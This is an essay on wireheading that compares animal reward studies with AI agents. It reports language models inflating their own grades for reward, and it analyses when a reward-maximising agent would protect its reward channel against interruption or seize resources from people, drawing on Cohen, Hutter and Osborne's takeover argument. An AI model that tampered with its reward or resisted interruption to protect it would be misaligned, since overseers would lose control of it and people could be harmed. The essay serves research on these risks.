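In Metoyer's grid worlds, finishing the task added to the agent's reward even after it had tampered. Africa and Ting, in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, studied a case where finishing the task added nothing. They trained two fairly small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to judge whether film reviews were positive, do single-digit arithmetic and summarise news articles. In one version, the model answered and then graded itself between 0 and 1, and that grade was its reward. In a second, it also graded itself, but the reward came from an outside measure of the answer's quality. In a third, it gave no grade.

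When Llama graded its own summaries for reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 while accuracy stayed at about 0.05. With an outside grader, both were about 0.20. Models might simply be overconfident, which can be checked using the version in which the model's grade didn't count toward its reward. In that version, the grades for summaries exceeded accuracy by about 0.55, compared with about 0.92 when the grade was also the reward. Overconfidence therefore accounts for more than half of the gap, and control over the reward for most of the rest. On film reviews, where the right answer is clearer, the gap with self-grading was only about 0.20.

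Africa and Ting also prove that wireheading is the best policy under certain conditions. Suppose an agent can always choose an action that pays 1, the most possible per step, while working on the task pays at most some lower amount r. With a discount factor of γ, wireheading forever is worth 1/(1 − γ). Working for one step and wireheading from then on is worth at most r + γ/(1 − γ). The difference is at least

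1/(1 − γ) − r − γ/(1 − γ) = 1 − r

which is above 0 for any discount factor. If honest work pays at most 0.75, each step of it costs the agent at least 0.25. The reward here is limited at each step but not in total, whereas in Metoyer's worlds relief runs out and only the task can add more.

The proof shows that the model should give itself top marks, but not that it should answer badly, because the answer and the grade are separate parts of its output. Mistral inflated its grades in arithmetic but still got about 75% of the answers right. It may be that Mistral could already do the sums and nothing in training made it stop. This seems more likely than Africa and Ting's suggestion that a capable model might treat the task and the grade as two sources of reward that add up, because a right answer earned nothing in this version.

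### Bounded needs without a shortcut

A machine's limit can also fail when the machine has no way to tamper with it. *From homeostasis to resource sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024) presents tests in a small grid world where the agent has to eat and drink enough but not too much. The agent can observe how full it is but can change that reading only by eating or drinking.

In the simplest test, the agent had to eat as much as possible. A standard learning algorithm called DQN scored about 19.9 after training, as good as a program with hand-written rules, while random behaviour scored 0.85. When overeating also lowered the score, the hand-written program scored 8.2, but the trained agents scored between −90.7 and −92.4, about the same as random behaviour at −90.8. These results are from tests on new layouts. Training and testing on the same layout helped DQN a little, but its best average was still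 −72.9. The hand-written program's score shows that the test can be passed, so the trained agents failed because they couldn't learn to stop eating.

The language model GPT-4o mini scored −92.8 on this test, which was no better, but Pihlakas ran it only once. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) removed the grid and gave language models the numbers as text. At each of 100 steps, GPT-4o mini or Claude 3.5 Haiku read the current level of a need and chose how much to consume, while random changes pushed the level up and down. The model earned 1 point for each unit consumed but lost 10 for each unit by which the level was too far from its target. Each model attempted each test ten times.

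With one need, both models mostly kept the level near its target. With two independent needs, they often began well and then pushed one level far above its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini consumed 35 units of one resource at step 35 and 325 at step 99, usually raising the amount by 5 each step. The level ended almost 11,000 above its target of 100. By then, the model was earning about 300 per step for consumption and losing about 110,000 for excess. Meanwhile, it kept the other level within a few units of its target.

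As with Metoyer's agents, this behaviour scored badly on the measure the designers gave the model. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest several causes, including a tendency for a model to continue the pattern of its own earlier actions, but did not test which were responsible. They report selected runs rather than overall success rates, so it's hard to say how common the failure was. Both models date from 2024 and are much weaker than current ones, which may well manage two needs without trouble. The results do show that a machine can appear to understand the idea of "enough" but soon stop acting on it, so a designer can't assume that a limit written into the reward will limit the behaviour.

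### No threat to the reward

None of these agents had to protect its reward channel. In Metoyer's worlds the reset button always worked, nobody could remove it, and the agent's only possessions were objects such as the key. Finishing the task ended the episode, but a satisfied agent gains nothing from a longer episode under this reward, and an agent moving almost at random would rarely find the goal. The long episodes are therefore weak evidence that the agent was trying to stay switched on. The penalty for each press was the closest thing to interference, and the agent had no action that could change it. The language models that graded themselves could write only an answer and a grade, and nobody tried to take the grading away from them.

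A few of the tests by Pihlakas come closer. In one, predators wander around the grid and injure the agent if it steps on them. DQN learned to avoid them, scoring about 19, while random behaviour scored −3.8. But it had met them many times in training, and it risked a penalty, not the loss of its reward channel. In another test, two agents share a patch of food that only one can use at a time, so either could keep it for itself. With changing layouts, the trained agents scored between −82 and −90, and random behaviour scored −87. Scores that low could mean that the agents refused to share or that they rarely found the food. Pihlakas also plans to test whether an agent under observation will seize a better reward at another agent's expense, but has not reported results.

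The experiments, like Olds's, therefore can't show whether the idle view or the seizure view is correct. Under both views, an agent should behave the same way if nothing threatens its reward and it has no means of responding to a threat.

Researchers could test this by extending Metoyer's grid. A second program could move towards a switch that permanently disables the reset button, and the agent could lock the switch for a penalty of 0.1. If losing the button would reduce the agent's reward by about 1.1, as in the example of slowly growing needs, locking the switch would be worthwhile whenever the chance of losing the button was above about 9%. If the agent learned to lock the switch, that would be evidence against the idle view. Failure to learn this would be harder to interpret, because Metoyer's agents had already missed a much larger reward that was typically only 17 steps away.

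## Tolerance

Tolerance develops when a repeated dose or stimulus has less effect, so that an animal needs more of it to get the same effect. Fatigue and hunger can draw an animal away from its reward, but tolerance makes it seek more. Heavy drug users often develop tolerance, which could explain some of the scheming that makes addicts a popular example among people who argue that machines would seize their reward. Rats that stimulate their own brains seem to develop little or no tolerance.

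### Why pleasures fade

Solomon and Corbit (1974), in *An Opponent-Process Theory of Motivation*, proposed that each pleasant or unpleasant feeling triggers a slower reaction of the opposite kind. They call the direct reaction the *a* process and the opposing reaction the *b* process. The *a* process starts and stops quickly with the stimulus, whereas the *b* process builds up and fades slowly. A person's feeling at any moment is the difference, *a* − *b*.

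A pleasure is therefore strongest at the start, before b has built up, and then settles at a lower level. When the stimulus ends, a disappears and b lingers, so the person feels worse than before it began. With repetition, b starts sooner, grows stronger and lasts longer, while a hardly changes. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a is 10 units whenever the stimulus is present:

| | a | b, once built up | Feeling during the stimulus | Feeling just after it stops |
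|---|---|---|---|---|
| First few times | 10 | 4 | 6 | −4 |
| After many times | 10 | 9 | 1 | −9 |

Solomon and Corbit describe this pattern in opiate users. The early injections bring a rush of pleasure, followed by some craving and discomfort. After several weeks of repeated doses, the rush is gone and the drug makes the user feel roughly normal, but going without it has become agonising.

The most exact measurements that Solomon and Corbit report come from an unpleasant stimulus, electric shocks given to dogs. The first shocks sped up the dogs' hearts, in some cases by 150 beats a minute. When a shock ended, the heart rate often dropped 20 to 30 beats below normal and took up to a minute to recover. After several sessions, the shocks barely raised the heart rate, but the drop afterwards was sometimes more than 50 beats and could last two to five minutes. The evidence on pleasures is mostly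 descriptive, so it gives weaker support to the claim that all strong feelings work this way.

A b process doesn't always lead to addiction. Solomon and Corbit describe a dog that ate a single sweet, then stared tensely at the experimenter's hand for 15 to 30 seconds before losing interest. Its craving ended without another sweet. Addiction requires an unpleasant, long-lasting after-effect that goes away when the user takes more of the drug. Solomon later argued in *The Opponent-Process Theory of Acquired Motivation* (1980) that tolerance and withdrawal create motives the person or animal didn't have before the first exposure.

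### A baseline that moves

*Drug Addiction, Dysregulation of Reward, and Allostasis* (Koob and Le Moal, 2001) extended this theory to explain why addiction gets worse and why people relapse long after they stop. If a user waits long enough between doses, b fades and the next dose starts from a normal mood, but a frequent user takes the next dose while some of b remains. If b is still at 3, the user starts from −3 instead of 0. Over many doses, the starting point drifts further down.

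Koob and Le Moal call this process allostasis. The body responds to a persistent demand by changing a set point rather than returning to it, as it would in homeostasis. This keeps the body stable for a time but has harmful effects. Koob and Le Moal suggest that repeated drug use weakens the brain's reward systems and activates its stress systems. They cite evidence that injecting corticotropin-releasing factor, a stress-related chemical, into the brain raises the current an animal needs before brain stimulation becomes rewarding.

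On this account, a heavy user takes more of the drug partly to feel normal again. This hypothesis involves a long chain of causes, and experiments on rats have tested parts of it.

### Rats with six hours of cocaine a day

In 1998 Serge Ahmed and George Koob compared two groups of rats that could press a lever to inject themselves with cocaine. One group had the lever for one hour a day and the other for six. Each press delivered the same dose (0.75 mg per kg of body weight in the usual version of this procedure). Oxford University Press' *Animal Models of Compulsive Cocaine Use* reproduces the results for 12 sessions. The one-hour rats took a low, steady amount. The six-hour rats began to take more within a few sessions and were still increasing their intake at the end. They also took more in the first hour, so the increase did not come only from having more time.

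A follow-up, *Long-lasting increase in the set point for cocaine self-administration after escalation*, tested the rats at four doses, from 31.25 to 250 micrograms per injection, after 22 sessions. Rats in each group adjusted their pressing so that their total intake stayed roughly the same across doses, but the six-hour rats took nearly twice as much as the one-hour rats. When the experimenters cut the six-hour rats back to an hour a day, their intake fell very slowly and was still high two months later.

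This fits the idea that rats take another dose when the amount of drug in their bodies falls to a threshold. If the threshold in Tsibulsky and Norman's formula doubled from 1.7 to 3.4 mg per kg and nothing else changed, a rat would take about 1.8 times as much cocaine at a dose of 0.75 mg per kg, and almost exactly twice as much at very small doses. So the six-hour rats behaved as if long access had roughly doubled their threshold.

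A higher threshold could mean that cocaine had become less rewarding or that the rats had come to want it more. To find out which, Ahmed and colleagues (2002) implanted electrodes in the hypothalamus and found the weakest stimulating current that each rat would work for. As the six-hour rats' cocaine intake rose, they needed more and more current, while the one-hour rats needed about as much as rats that had never had cocaine. According to the review *Addiction is a Reward Deficit and Stress Surfeit Disorder*, the current needed rose before cocaine intake did, and the increase had not worn off by the next session. Rats with long access to methamphetamine or heroin gave similar results.

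The order of events suggests that the loss of reward caused the higher intake, though something else might have caused both. A later experiment gives better evidence because the researchers intervened. According to Oxford University Press, Willuhn and colleagues (2014) found that the short bursts of dopamine in rats' brains shrank as the rats took more cocaine. When the researchers gave the rats L-DOPA, which the brain converts to dopamine, their intake came back down.

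Other researchers think drug use escalates mainly because of a growing desire for the drug. Ramborger, Mosquera and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive salience, not psychomotor sensitization or tolerance, drives escalation of cocaine self-administration*, gave 37 rats ten two-hour sessions with cocaine and then about three weeks of six-hour sessions. At three points they also injected each rat with a fixed dose and filmed it to measure how far it moved. By the third test, 22 rats moved less than they had at first, which suggests tolerance, and 14 moved more. Both groups took similar amounts of cocaine and increased their intake over the weeks. A better predictor of intake was how much the rats moved around and approached the lever's position before a session began.

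These results count against tolerance only if movement is a good measure of it. Cocaine could become less pleasant for a rat without making it run around any less, so Koob and Le Moal's account may still be correct. But other evidence suggests that drugs can increase wanting. *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?* describes an experiment in which rats gave themselves heroin for ten days and afterwards worked harder for cocaine.

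Which account is right matters less for the comparison with machines, because long exposure made the rats take more of the drug whether it had lost some of its effect or they had come to want it more. Oxford University Press also describes a three-month experiment by Deroche-Gamonet and colleagues, in which the rats most prone to relapse came to take more cocaine even when each injection came with an electric shock to the feet. The least relapse-prone rats showed no such change, so not every animal responds to long exposure in this way.

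### Brain stimulation keeps its effect

Olds's rats pressed at the same rate for months, but this is limited evidence against tolerance because a rat already pressing as fast as it can might keep up that rate after the current has lost some of its effect. One of his results avoids this problem. With the electrode in a particular part of the septal area, 10 microamperes was just enough to make a rat press, and the rat pressed no faster at 150. Olds reports that the same rat showed this pattern every day for eight months. If it had become tolerant, 10 microamperes should have stopped being enough.

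*Encore* (Petković and Chaudhury, 2022), a review of animal models of depression, lists the absence of tolerance as an advantage of brain stimulation. Researchers can use the stimulation to track an animal's response to reward over long periods, because the response stays stable unless something else, such as stress, changes it. The 2002 cocaine experiment relied on this stability. The rats without long access to cocaine also stimulated their brains repeatedly, and they didn't need more current over time.

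This is hard for the opponent-process theory to explain, because a rat that gives itself thousands of rewarding pulses a day should develop a strong b process. Perhaps the electrode acts downstream of the point where b is subtracted, just as it seems to act downstream of the stomach's signals of fullness. But that can't be the whole explanation, because heavy cocaine use weakens the effect of the current. Olds's rats also showed little sign of withdrawal. When he cut off the current to one of them, it soon went to sleep.

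The rats that Furlanetti and colleagues stimulated continuously for weeks may be an exception. Their extra movement faded within days, perhaps because they were becoming tolerant or perhaps because they had finished exploring their cages. The researchers found no sign of withdrawal. After they turned the current off, the rats moved about 11 to 16% less than on the last day of stimulation, but this may only have been a return to normal. Tests of anxiety and despair showed no effect of the treatment.

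### Whether a machine without tolerance would be idle

Tolerance can't by itself explain why animals fail to secure their supply. If tolerance kept them passive, animals without it would do more to get their reward. But the cocaine rats took more over time, while the rats with electrodes, which had no obvious tolerance, kept pressing the same lever at the same rate.

A machine has no tolerance unless somebody builds it in. A reward of 1 would be worth as much to the machine after a million steps as on the first, so it would lack one of the addict's reasons for expanding the supply. This gives the idle view some support, but the view also needs a ceiling on reward, because without one a reward of 2 is better than 1 even if the machine never gets used to 1.

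Even with both, the machine may act to make its constant reward last. In the earlier example, an agent had a 1% chance per step of losing its supply for good, and removing that risk was worth about 50. If tolerance had reduced the effect of each reward to a tenth, and losing the reward caused no withdrawal, removing the risk would be worth only about 5. A machine whose reward never fades therefore has less reason than an addict to enlarge its supply, but more reason to protect what it has.

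Withdrawal complicates this comparison. In the opponent-process table, a beginner's feeling is 6 with the stimulus and −4 just after losing it, while a heavy user's is 1 and −9. The heavy user feels worse either way, but the immediate difference is 10 units for both, so he has as much at stake in the next dose as the beginner. If he takes larger doses, he may be trying to get back to a certain level of feeling. A machine that simply maximises its reward has no such level to get back to, but it can still have an incentive to avoid losing the reward it has.

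Solomon and Corbit describe ducklings that protect a continuing reward. A newly hatched duckling shown a moving object becomes attached to it and cries when it goes away, and cries more with repetition. Ducklings can learn to push a pole to bring the object into view, and they will also work to keep it from disappearing. This is closer to what the seizure view predicts than anything Olds's rats did. Solomon and Corbit think the ducklings do it to avoid the unpleasant b process. A machine would lack that process, but losing a reward can be enough of a motive without added distress. For an agent that maximises reward, dropping from 1 to 0 is a loss of 1 per step, even if 0 feels like nothing.

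The reply to the idle view therefore holds even without tolerance, but it still requires a machine that can work out, or learn, what might interrupt its reward. The ducklings experienced the interruption many times before they learned to prevent it.

### Running averages in training

Something like adaptation does occur when machines are trained. Many training methods subtract a running average from the reward before using it to change the agent, which makes training steadier. An action then becomes more likely if it brought more reward than usual, and less likely if it brought less.

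Suppose an agent has been earning 0.2 per step, so its running average m is 0.2. After each step, the training program moves m a tenth of the way towards the latest reward r:

new m = m + 0.1 × (r − m)

The agent then finds a way to set its reward to 1. The first faked reward is 0.8 above the average, so it strongly reinforces the action that produced it. The average rises to 0.28, so the second faked reward is only 0.72 above it, and the third is 0.648 above it. About 40 steps later, the faked reward is still 1 but less than 0.01 above the average, so it hardly changes the agent's behaviour.

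If somebody then restores the original reward of 0.2, the difference is about −0.8, and it fades only as the average falls. The pattern looks much like Solomon and Corbit's, with a peak, a decline while the stimulus stays the same, and an opposite reaction when it stops. Unlike the running average, which adapts at the same speed every time, the b process gets faster and stronger with use.

A more important difference is that the subtraction alters learning and creates no felt deficit or craving. When the result is 0, the training program leaves the agent as it is. By then the agent has learned to fake its reward, and it keeps doing so because nothing is teaching it to stop. Unlike a rat that has become tolerant to cocaine and takes more, the agent does not escalate.

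The subtraction also leaves the ranking of actions unchanged. With the average at 1, faking the reward scores 0 and honest work scores −0.8, so faking is still better by 0.8. If the agent does something that makes it lose its reward channel, the drop in reward will teach it to avoid doing that again. The agent may therefore have learned to protect a steady reward that no longer changes its behaviour. A similar subtraction underlies the Numenta thread's argument that a machine's goals change only when its reward differs from its prediction.

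Many methods also rescale the reward by dividing it by a measure of how much it has been varying. PPO, the algorithm that trained Metoyer's grid-world agents, often includes this step. Some methods for training language models rescale rewards by comparing several answers to the same question. If two answers score 0 and 1, their average and standard deviation (a measure of spread) are both 0.5, so subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation gives −1 and +1. Scores of 0.99 and 1, which have an average of 0.995 and a standard deviation of 0.005, also become −1 and +1.

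Once an agent gets 99% of the maximum reward, rescaling can therefore train it as hard for the last 1% as it did for the first 99%. This is closer to what people mean by getting used to success, and it could produce the insatiable AI that Redwood Research worries about. When all the rewards are exactly equal, however, there are no differences to magnify, so the learning signal is zero. This happens when an agent has fixed its reward at 1, but not when it only sometimes succeeds in faking the reward.

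A designer could also put the subtraction into the agent's goal, so that the agent tries to maximise r − m. The result would be much more like tolerance. Because m moves by a tenth of r − m at each step, the total of r − m over any period is ten times the rise in m. An agent that starts with an average of 0.2 and fixes its reward at 1 can gain at most 10 × 0.8 = 8, ignoring discounting, however long it runs. Once its average has reached 1, it is like the agent with artificial needs when those needs are all at 0. It loses nothing by being switched off, but if somebody leaves it running and cuts its reward to 0, it will lose a total of 10 as the average falls.

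That holds only if the reward can't go above 1. Without that limit, the agent can keep gaining by making its reward grow. To stay 1 unit ahead of its average, it has to raise the reward by 0.1 at every step. At first it can do this by writing larger numbers into its reward register, which takes almost no resources. Once the register reaches the largest number it can hold, the agent needs a bigger one, which gives it a reason to acquire more hardware. A machine without tolerance and with a fixed maximum reward would not have this reason.

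## Limits on foresight

Olds's rats did nothing to secure their supply of current, and satiation, fatigue, hunger and tolerance don't explain why. Perhaps rats can't plan far enough ahead. They might not know what their reward depends on, or they might care too little about later reward to protect it. Or they might be unable to act to satisfy a desire they don't feel yet. A machine could have any one of these limits without the others.

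### What a rodent knows about its reward

Rodents quickly learn what their actions do. In *Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine Neurons in the Substantia Nigra* (2013), mice pressed a lever for pulses of laser light that activated dopamine neurons in the midbrain. When the experimenters turned off the laser but left the lever in place, the mice immediately pressed less, whereas animals that press for food give up more gradually. The mice returned to their old rate when the laser came back on.

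The sudden drop may have occurred because the mice noticed that pressing no longer worked, or because each pulse had driven the next press, so that the drive disappeared along with the pulses. A further test helps to separate these explanations. The experimenters delivered a pulse automatically every 10 seconds as long as a mouse left the lever alone, and each press delayed the stimulation by 15 seconds. Pressing fell quickly in all the mice over three sessions. Because they could still get pulses, a lack of stimulation poorly explains the decline. They seem to have learned that pressing now reduced their reward.

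The mice learned only about the lever. They had no way to learn from inside the box that a person controlled the laser and might one day remove it. The "cold and calculating" man in the Numenta thread, by contrast, knows which people he depends on.

Some machines have the same limit as the mice. *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) distinguishes model-based agents, which learn a model of their environment and plan with it, from model-free agents, which learn only how much reward to expect from each action in each situation. DQN, the algorithm that failed to stop eating in Pihlakas's tests, is model-free. Everitt and Hutter add that the distinction is blurred in theory, because an agent may implicitly build a model to learn how much reward to expect.

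A model-free agent normally has to suffer a loss, probably many times, before it learns to avoid whatever led to it. If it permanently loses its reward channel, it cannot apply the lesson unless its designers restart it and let it try again. A model-based agent could work out the danger in advance from what it knows about switches and the people who use them.

### An urge that fades

Even a rat that knows where its reward comes from may stop wanting it after a short break. When Olds cut off the current, his rat went to sleep, but it started pressing again after one free pulse. Psychologists call this priming. Sax and Gallistel (1991) found that priming a rat well took substantially more current than rewarding it enough to keep it working at its best. They concluded that priming is "a transient excitement" produced by one or more very large rewards.

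On this account, a pulse leaves a lasting memory of how good it was and an excitement that fades. *Runway performance of rats for brain stimulation or food reward* provides some evidence that these are different. When the experimenters changed the free pulses given before a run, known as priming, the rats' speed changed in a single step. When they changed the pulses waiting at the end of the runway, speed changed gradually, as the rats learned what the new reward was worth. Making the rats hungry had a sudden effect, as priming did.

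As the excitement from earlier stimulation fades, a rat's choices can change. *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry* (Pallikaras and Shizgal, 2022) discusses evidence that thirsty rats preferred stimulation to water shortly after receiving stimulation, but preferred water after a longer delay. The fading would also explain why experimenters disagree about whether rats warm up, starting each day slowly and then running faster. Rats should warm up when their runs follow each other closely, but not when the runs are 15 minutes apart, because the excitement has gone by the next run.

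If the urge fades this quickly, a rat that stops pressing the lever no longer much wants the current, so it has little reason to use the break to protect its supply. While it is pressing, it has no time to do anything else.

Olds's maze experiment shows that this can't be the whole explanation. Eight rats ran a maze to reach a pedal that gave them one pulse of current, and another seven ran it for food. All had gone 24 hours without eating. After each pulse the pedal swung out of reach, and the rat had to run the maze again from where it was. Over four days, the time rats took on their first run of the day for current fell from over 100 seconds to about 12, although before that run they had received what Olds called "no pretaste of the electric stimulus to whet its desire".

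The rats were equally hungry every day, so hunger doesn't explain the improvement, though it can make some stimulation more attractive. They may have run faster partly because the maze had become familiar. Still, they evidently remembered overnight where the current was and wanted it enough to go straight there.

This is compatible with the thirsty rats' choice of water. Olds's rats had no more attractive option in the maze, whereas the thirsty rats could drink. The desire that remains after a long break may be strong enough to get a rat through a maze but weaker than thirst.

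The maze result is good evidence that rats can pursue a reward they last received a day earlier. It isn't evidence that they can secure one for the following day, because the pedal was ready each time and they only had to reach it.

A machine that plans to maximise reward calculates the value of future reward from its model of the world and its discount factor, not from an excitement that fades. As long as it retains the information that the reward exists, that value is the same whether the last reward arrived a second ago or a month ago. It could lose this information, as a language model might if it started each session without any record of earlier ones.

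### How delay weakens a reward

*Reinforcement delay of one second severely impairs acquisition of brain self-stimulation* (Black, Belluzzi and Stein, 1985) describes an effect of delay on learning. A rat can do several things in a second, and if the current arrives after it has turned away from the lever, it may not connect the current with pressing the lever. This differs from discounting, in which an animal knows that the reward is coming but values it less because it comes later.

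Experimenters measure discounting by offering a choice between a small reward now and a larger one later. The psychologist James Mazur found that a simple formula describes the results well:

V = A / (1 + kD)

Here A is the value of the reward if received immediately, D is the delay, V is the value of the delayed reward, and k measures how steeply the animal discounts. Rats and pigeons working for food or water often behave as though a reward loses half its value within seconds or tens of seconds.

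Suppose, for illustration, that k is 0.1 per second. A reward 10 seconds away is then worth half as much as an immediate one, one an hour away about 0.3% as much, and one a day away about 0.01%. A rat that discounted rewards this steeply would give up very little stimulation today to protect its supply for tomorrow.

Over long delays, the formula reduces a reward's value less than a constant discount factor does. A factor of about 0.93 per second also halves the value of a reward 10 seconds away, but it halves the value again for every further 10 seconds, so the value of a reward an hour away is halved 360 times, to practically nothing.

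An animal's choices between levers may be a poor guide to how it treats the future in general. Many animals that are impatient in the laboratory store food for the winter, probably by instinct rather than by weighing one season against another. Electrodes are new to rats, so rats have no such instinct to protect a supply of current, and an impatient rat would not plan far enough ahead to guard the switch for later use.

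### Needs an animal doesn't feel yet

People who have just eaten still buy food for the next day. According to the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis, other animals can't act for a need they don't currently have. Suddendorf and Corballis named the hypothesis in *Mental time travel and the evolution of the human mind* (1997). It allows for some planning, such as a hungry ape preparing a stick to reach food, because the ape already feels the hunger it is planning for.

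In *Anticipation of future events in squirrel monkeys and rats*, Naqshbandi and Roberts (2006) gave animals a choice between a small and a large amount of food that would make them thirsty. The experimenters had taken away the animals' water, and brought it back sooner if an animal chose the small amount. The monkeys gradually switched to the small amount, although they weren't thirsty when they chose. The rats kept choosing the large one. This is some evidence for the hypothesis in rats, though they may just have failed to connect their choice with its much later effect.

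The best-known evidence against the hypothesis comes from western scrub-jays, birds that hide food and return for it. In *Planning for the future by western scrub-jays* (2007), Raby, Alexis and colleagues kept each bird in one compartment on some mornings, where it got breakfast, and in another on other mornings, where it got none. One evening, the birds unexpectedly received pine nuts that they could hide in either compartment. They hid more in the one where they had gone without breakfast. In a second experiment, each compartment offered a different kind of breakfast, and the birds tended to store in each the food it usually lacked.

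A bird might store food in a place that it associates with hunger without expecting to be hungry there again. Correia, Dickinson and Clayton tested more directly whether jays plan for future needs in *Western scrub-jays anticipate future needs independently of their current motivational state* (2007). A jay that has just eaten a lot of one food prefers a different one. Some birds ate their fill of one of two foods before hiding both. Just before they could recover what they had hidden, they ate their fill of the second food, so they would now want the first. On the first trial, the birds mostly hid the food they wanted at the time. On later trials, they switched towards the food they would want when they returned.

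Ravens can prepare for the future with objects they don't naturally store. In *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering* (2017), Kabadayi and Osvath taught five ravens to open a box of food by dropping a stone into it. They then removed the box and offered the birds a tray with the stone among useless objects. The birds usually took the stone, and used it when the box came back 15 minutes later. They also did well when they had to wait overnight. In another test, they often preferred the tool to a small piece of food they could eat immediately.

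Critics replied that the stone had brought the ravens food before, so the birds might have picked it because they had come to value it, without imagining the box's return. Johan Lind supported this reply with a computer simulation in *What can associative learning do for planning?* (2018). His simulated animal had no model of the future, but it reproduced much of the ravens' success by learning from experience how valuable each object and action was.

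The simulation is also relevant to machines, because it shows that a model-free learner can prepare for the future without representing it. But this preparation depends on past rewards. The ravens had used the stone and the box many times, whereas a machine might have to protect its reward from an interruption that has never happened before.

The Bischof-Köhler hypothesis, which holds that animals cannot act on needs they don't currently feel, only partly explains why Olds's rats did not protect their future supply of current. A rat pressing the lever already wanted current, so protecting the next day's supply would have served a desire it had at the time. The hypothesis would matter mainly during breaks, after the urge had faded. The rats did not know about the experimenter's switch and could not reach it, and these facts are better explanations because they applied all the time.

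The jays secure their supply by storing food where they expect to go hungry, so it would be wrong to assume that animals are normally passive once they have a reward. But jays naturally hoard food, and these experiments give no evidence that they would also act to secure a supply of brain stimulation.

### The same reward with a longer horizon

Discounting can decide whether a machine protects its reward even if it understands the danger perfectly. Suppose a machine has set its reward to 1 per step, the most it can receive, and has a 0.001 chance at each step of losing it for good. It can carry on as it is, or it can spend ten steps on work that will cut the risk to 0.0001 per step. It gets no reward during those ten steps, and the old risk continues until they are over. The two plans are worth

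idle: 1 / (1 − 0.999γ)

protect: (0.999γ)¹⁰ / (1 − 0.9999γ)

In the first formula, each reward counts 0.999γ times as much as the one before it, because it comes a step later and might not come at all.

| Discount factor γ | Value of idling | Value of protecting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9.9 | 3.4 |
| 0.99 | 91.0 | 88.7 |
| 0.991 | 100.1 | 99.4 |
| 0.992 | 111.2 | 112.8 |
| 0.9999 | 909 | 4,950 |

With a discount factor of 0.9, the machine does much better by idling than by protecting its reward. At 0.9999, protecting the reward is worth more than five times as much as idling. The better plan changes between 0.991 and 0.992. The reward and its ceiling are the same in every case, and the ceiling limits the reward at each step but not the total. Changing only how heavily the machine weighs future reward can therefore change the predicted behavior from idling to protecting the reward.

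The length of a step determines how far ahead such a machine looks in real time. At a discount factor of 0.992, a reward loses half its value in about 86 steps, which is under a minute and a half if each step takes a second and nearly three months if each takes a day. A rat for which reward loses half its value every 10 seconds has a discount factor of about 0.93 per second, so on these numbers it would idle.

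The machine also has to predict that its reward could be interrupted. Otherwise it will idle even with a discount factor of 0.9999, because it predicts no benefit from the ten steps of work. But it doesn't have to predict that the work will probably succeed. If failed work leaves the risk at 0.001, a machine with this discount factor loses about 10 by trying and failing, and gains about 4,040 by succeeding. Trying is worthwhile if the chance of success is above about 1 in 400.

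These numbers apply only if the machine gives up its reward while it works. If the reward keeps coming, as in the earlier battery example, protecting is worth more than idling at any discount factor above zero. At 0.9, protecting would be worth 9.94 and idling 9.91. That difference is less than 3% of one step's reward, so a very slight dislike of effort would keep the machine idle.

### What Ring and Orseau's result assumes

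Ring and Orseau concluded that an agent that fakes its reward has the same best behaviour as an agent whose only task is to survive. Before they let the environment change the agent's code, their agents were immortal and had "nothing to lose by using the delusion box". An agent that can lose its code has to consider the future, and how far ahead it looks depends on its horizon.

Ring and Orseau use a window instead of a constant discount factor. The agent counts reward fully up to a fixed number of steps ahead and ignores any later reward, and the window moves forward with the agent. They say their discussion also applies to more general ways of weighting the future. In the example above, an agent that gives up its reward while working would idle if its window were much shorter than 165 steps and would protect its reward if the window were longer.

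The comparison with a survival agent holds for both kinds of window, because Ring and Orseau give both agents the same window. A survival agent with a short window won't work to avoid a danger beyond it. So the result implies that a wireheaded machine would go to great lengths to protect its code only if the machine also has a long window.

Ring and Orseau's proof covers an agent that already knows its environment fully. They also assume that something outside the environment runs the agent's code infinitely fast, so the agent always has time to find the best plan. A real machine would have to learn which events threaten it, and it would have limited time to plan.

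Learning could even make an agent more passive if it wants to survive. Ring and Orseau describe an environment that deletes the agent's program for one step whenever it takes a certain action, and then restores it. Once the agent thinks it likely enough that it is in such an environment, it never takes that action again, so it won't find out if the danger later disappears. An agent might look idle because it fears every unfamiliar action rather than because it is content.

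*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) describes an agent that doesn't discount the future at all. It cares only about the final state of the universe, which is divided into regions, and it chooses the best plan its resources allow. Suppose it doesn't care what happens in one region, perhaps the one where people live. Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that it will usually still take resources from there, since extra resources can't hurt its plans elsewhere and may help them. It will trade with others only as long as it gains more from trade than it would by force.

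A "cheap lunch" is a plan that uses resources but eventually replaces them, as solar panels generate the energy needed to make them. The wait doesn't matter to an agent that cares only about the final outcome. But to an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 per step, energy that arrives after 50 steps is worth about half a percent of the same energy now, so building the panels could easily be a bad choice. The argument for seizing resources is therefore strongest for agents that, unlike rats, don't discount the future.

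### The magic box

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) makes the most detailed argument that a far-sighted machine would seize control of its reward. The paper starts with an agent that, unlike Ring and Orseau's, doesn't know where its reward comes from. In The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter explain the argument using a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. A camera reads the number, and the agent receives it as reward.

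Everything the agent has experienced fits two hypotheses. Its reward could depend on the number on the box or on the number the camera sees. To test which is true, the agent can put a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. Its reward will match the number on the paper, and from then on it will try to maximise the number the camera sees.

Cohen and Hutter then argue that the agent will never stop trying to raise the probability that the camera will always see a 1. The agent can always use more energy to make the camera a little safer from asteroids, cosmic rays or people. It would therefore compete with people for all the usable energy on Earth, and Cohen and Hutter expect a sufficiently advanced agent to win.

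In an essay that followed the paper, Cohen's *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, he discusses its six assumptions one by one. In simpler terms, they are:

1. The agent is at least as good as a person at forming hypotheses about an unfamiliar environment.
2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning, and acts rationally on them.
3. It doesn't start with a strong bias against the hypothesis that its reward comes from the physical signal.
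4. It can test that hypothesis at little cost.
5. If no theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can beat a weaker one at a game, if winning is possible.

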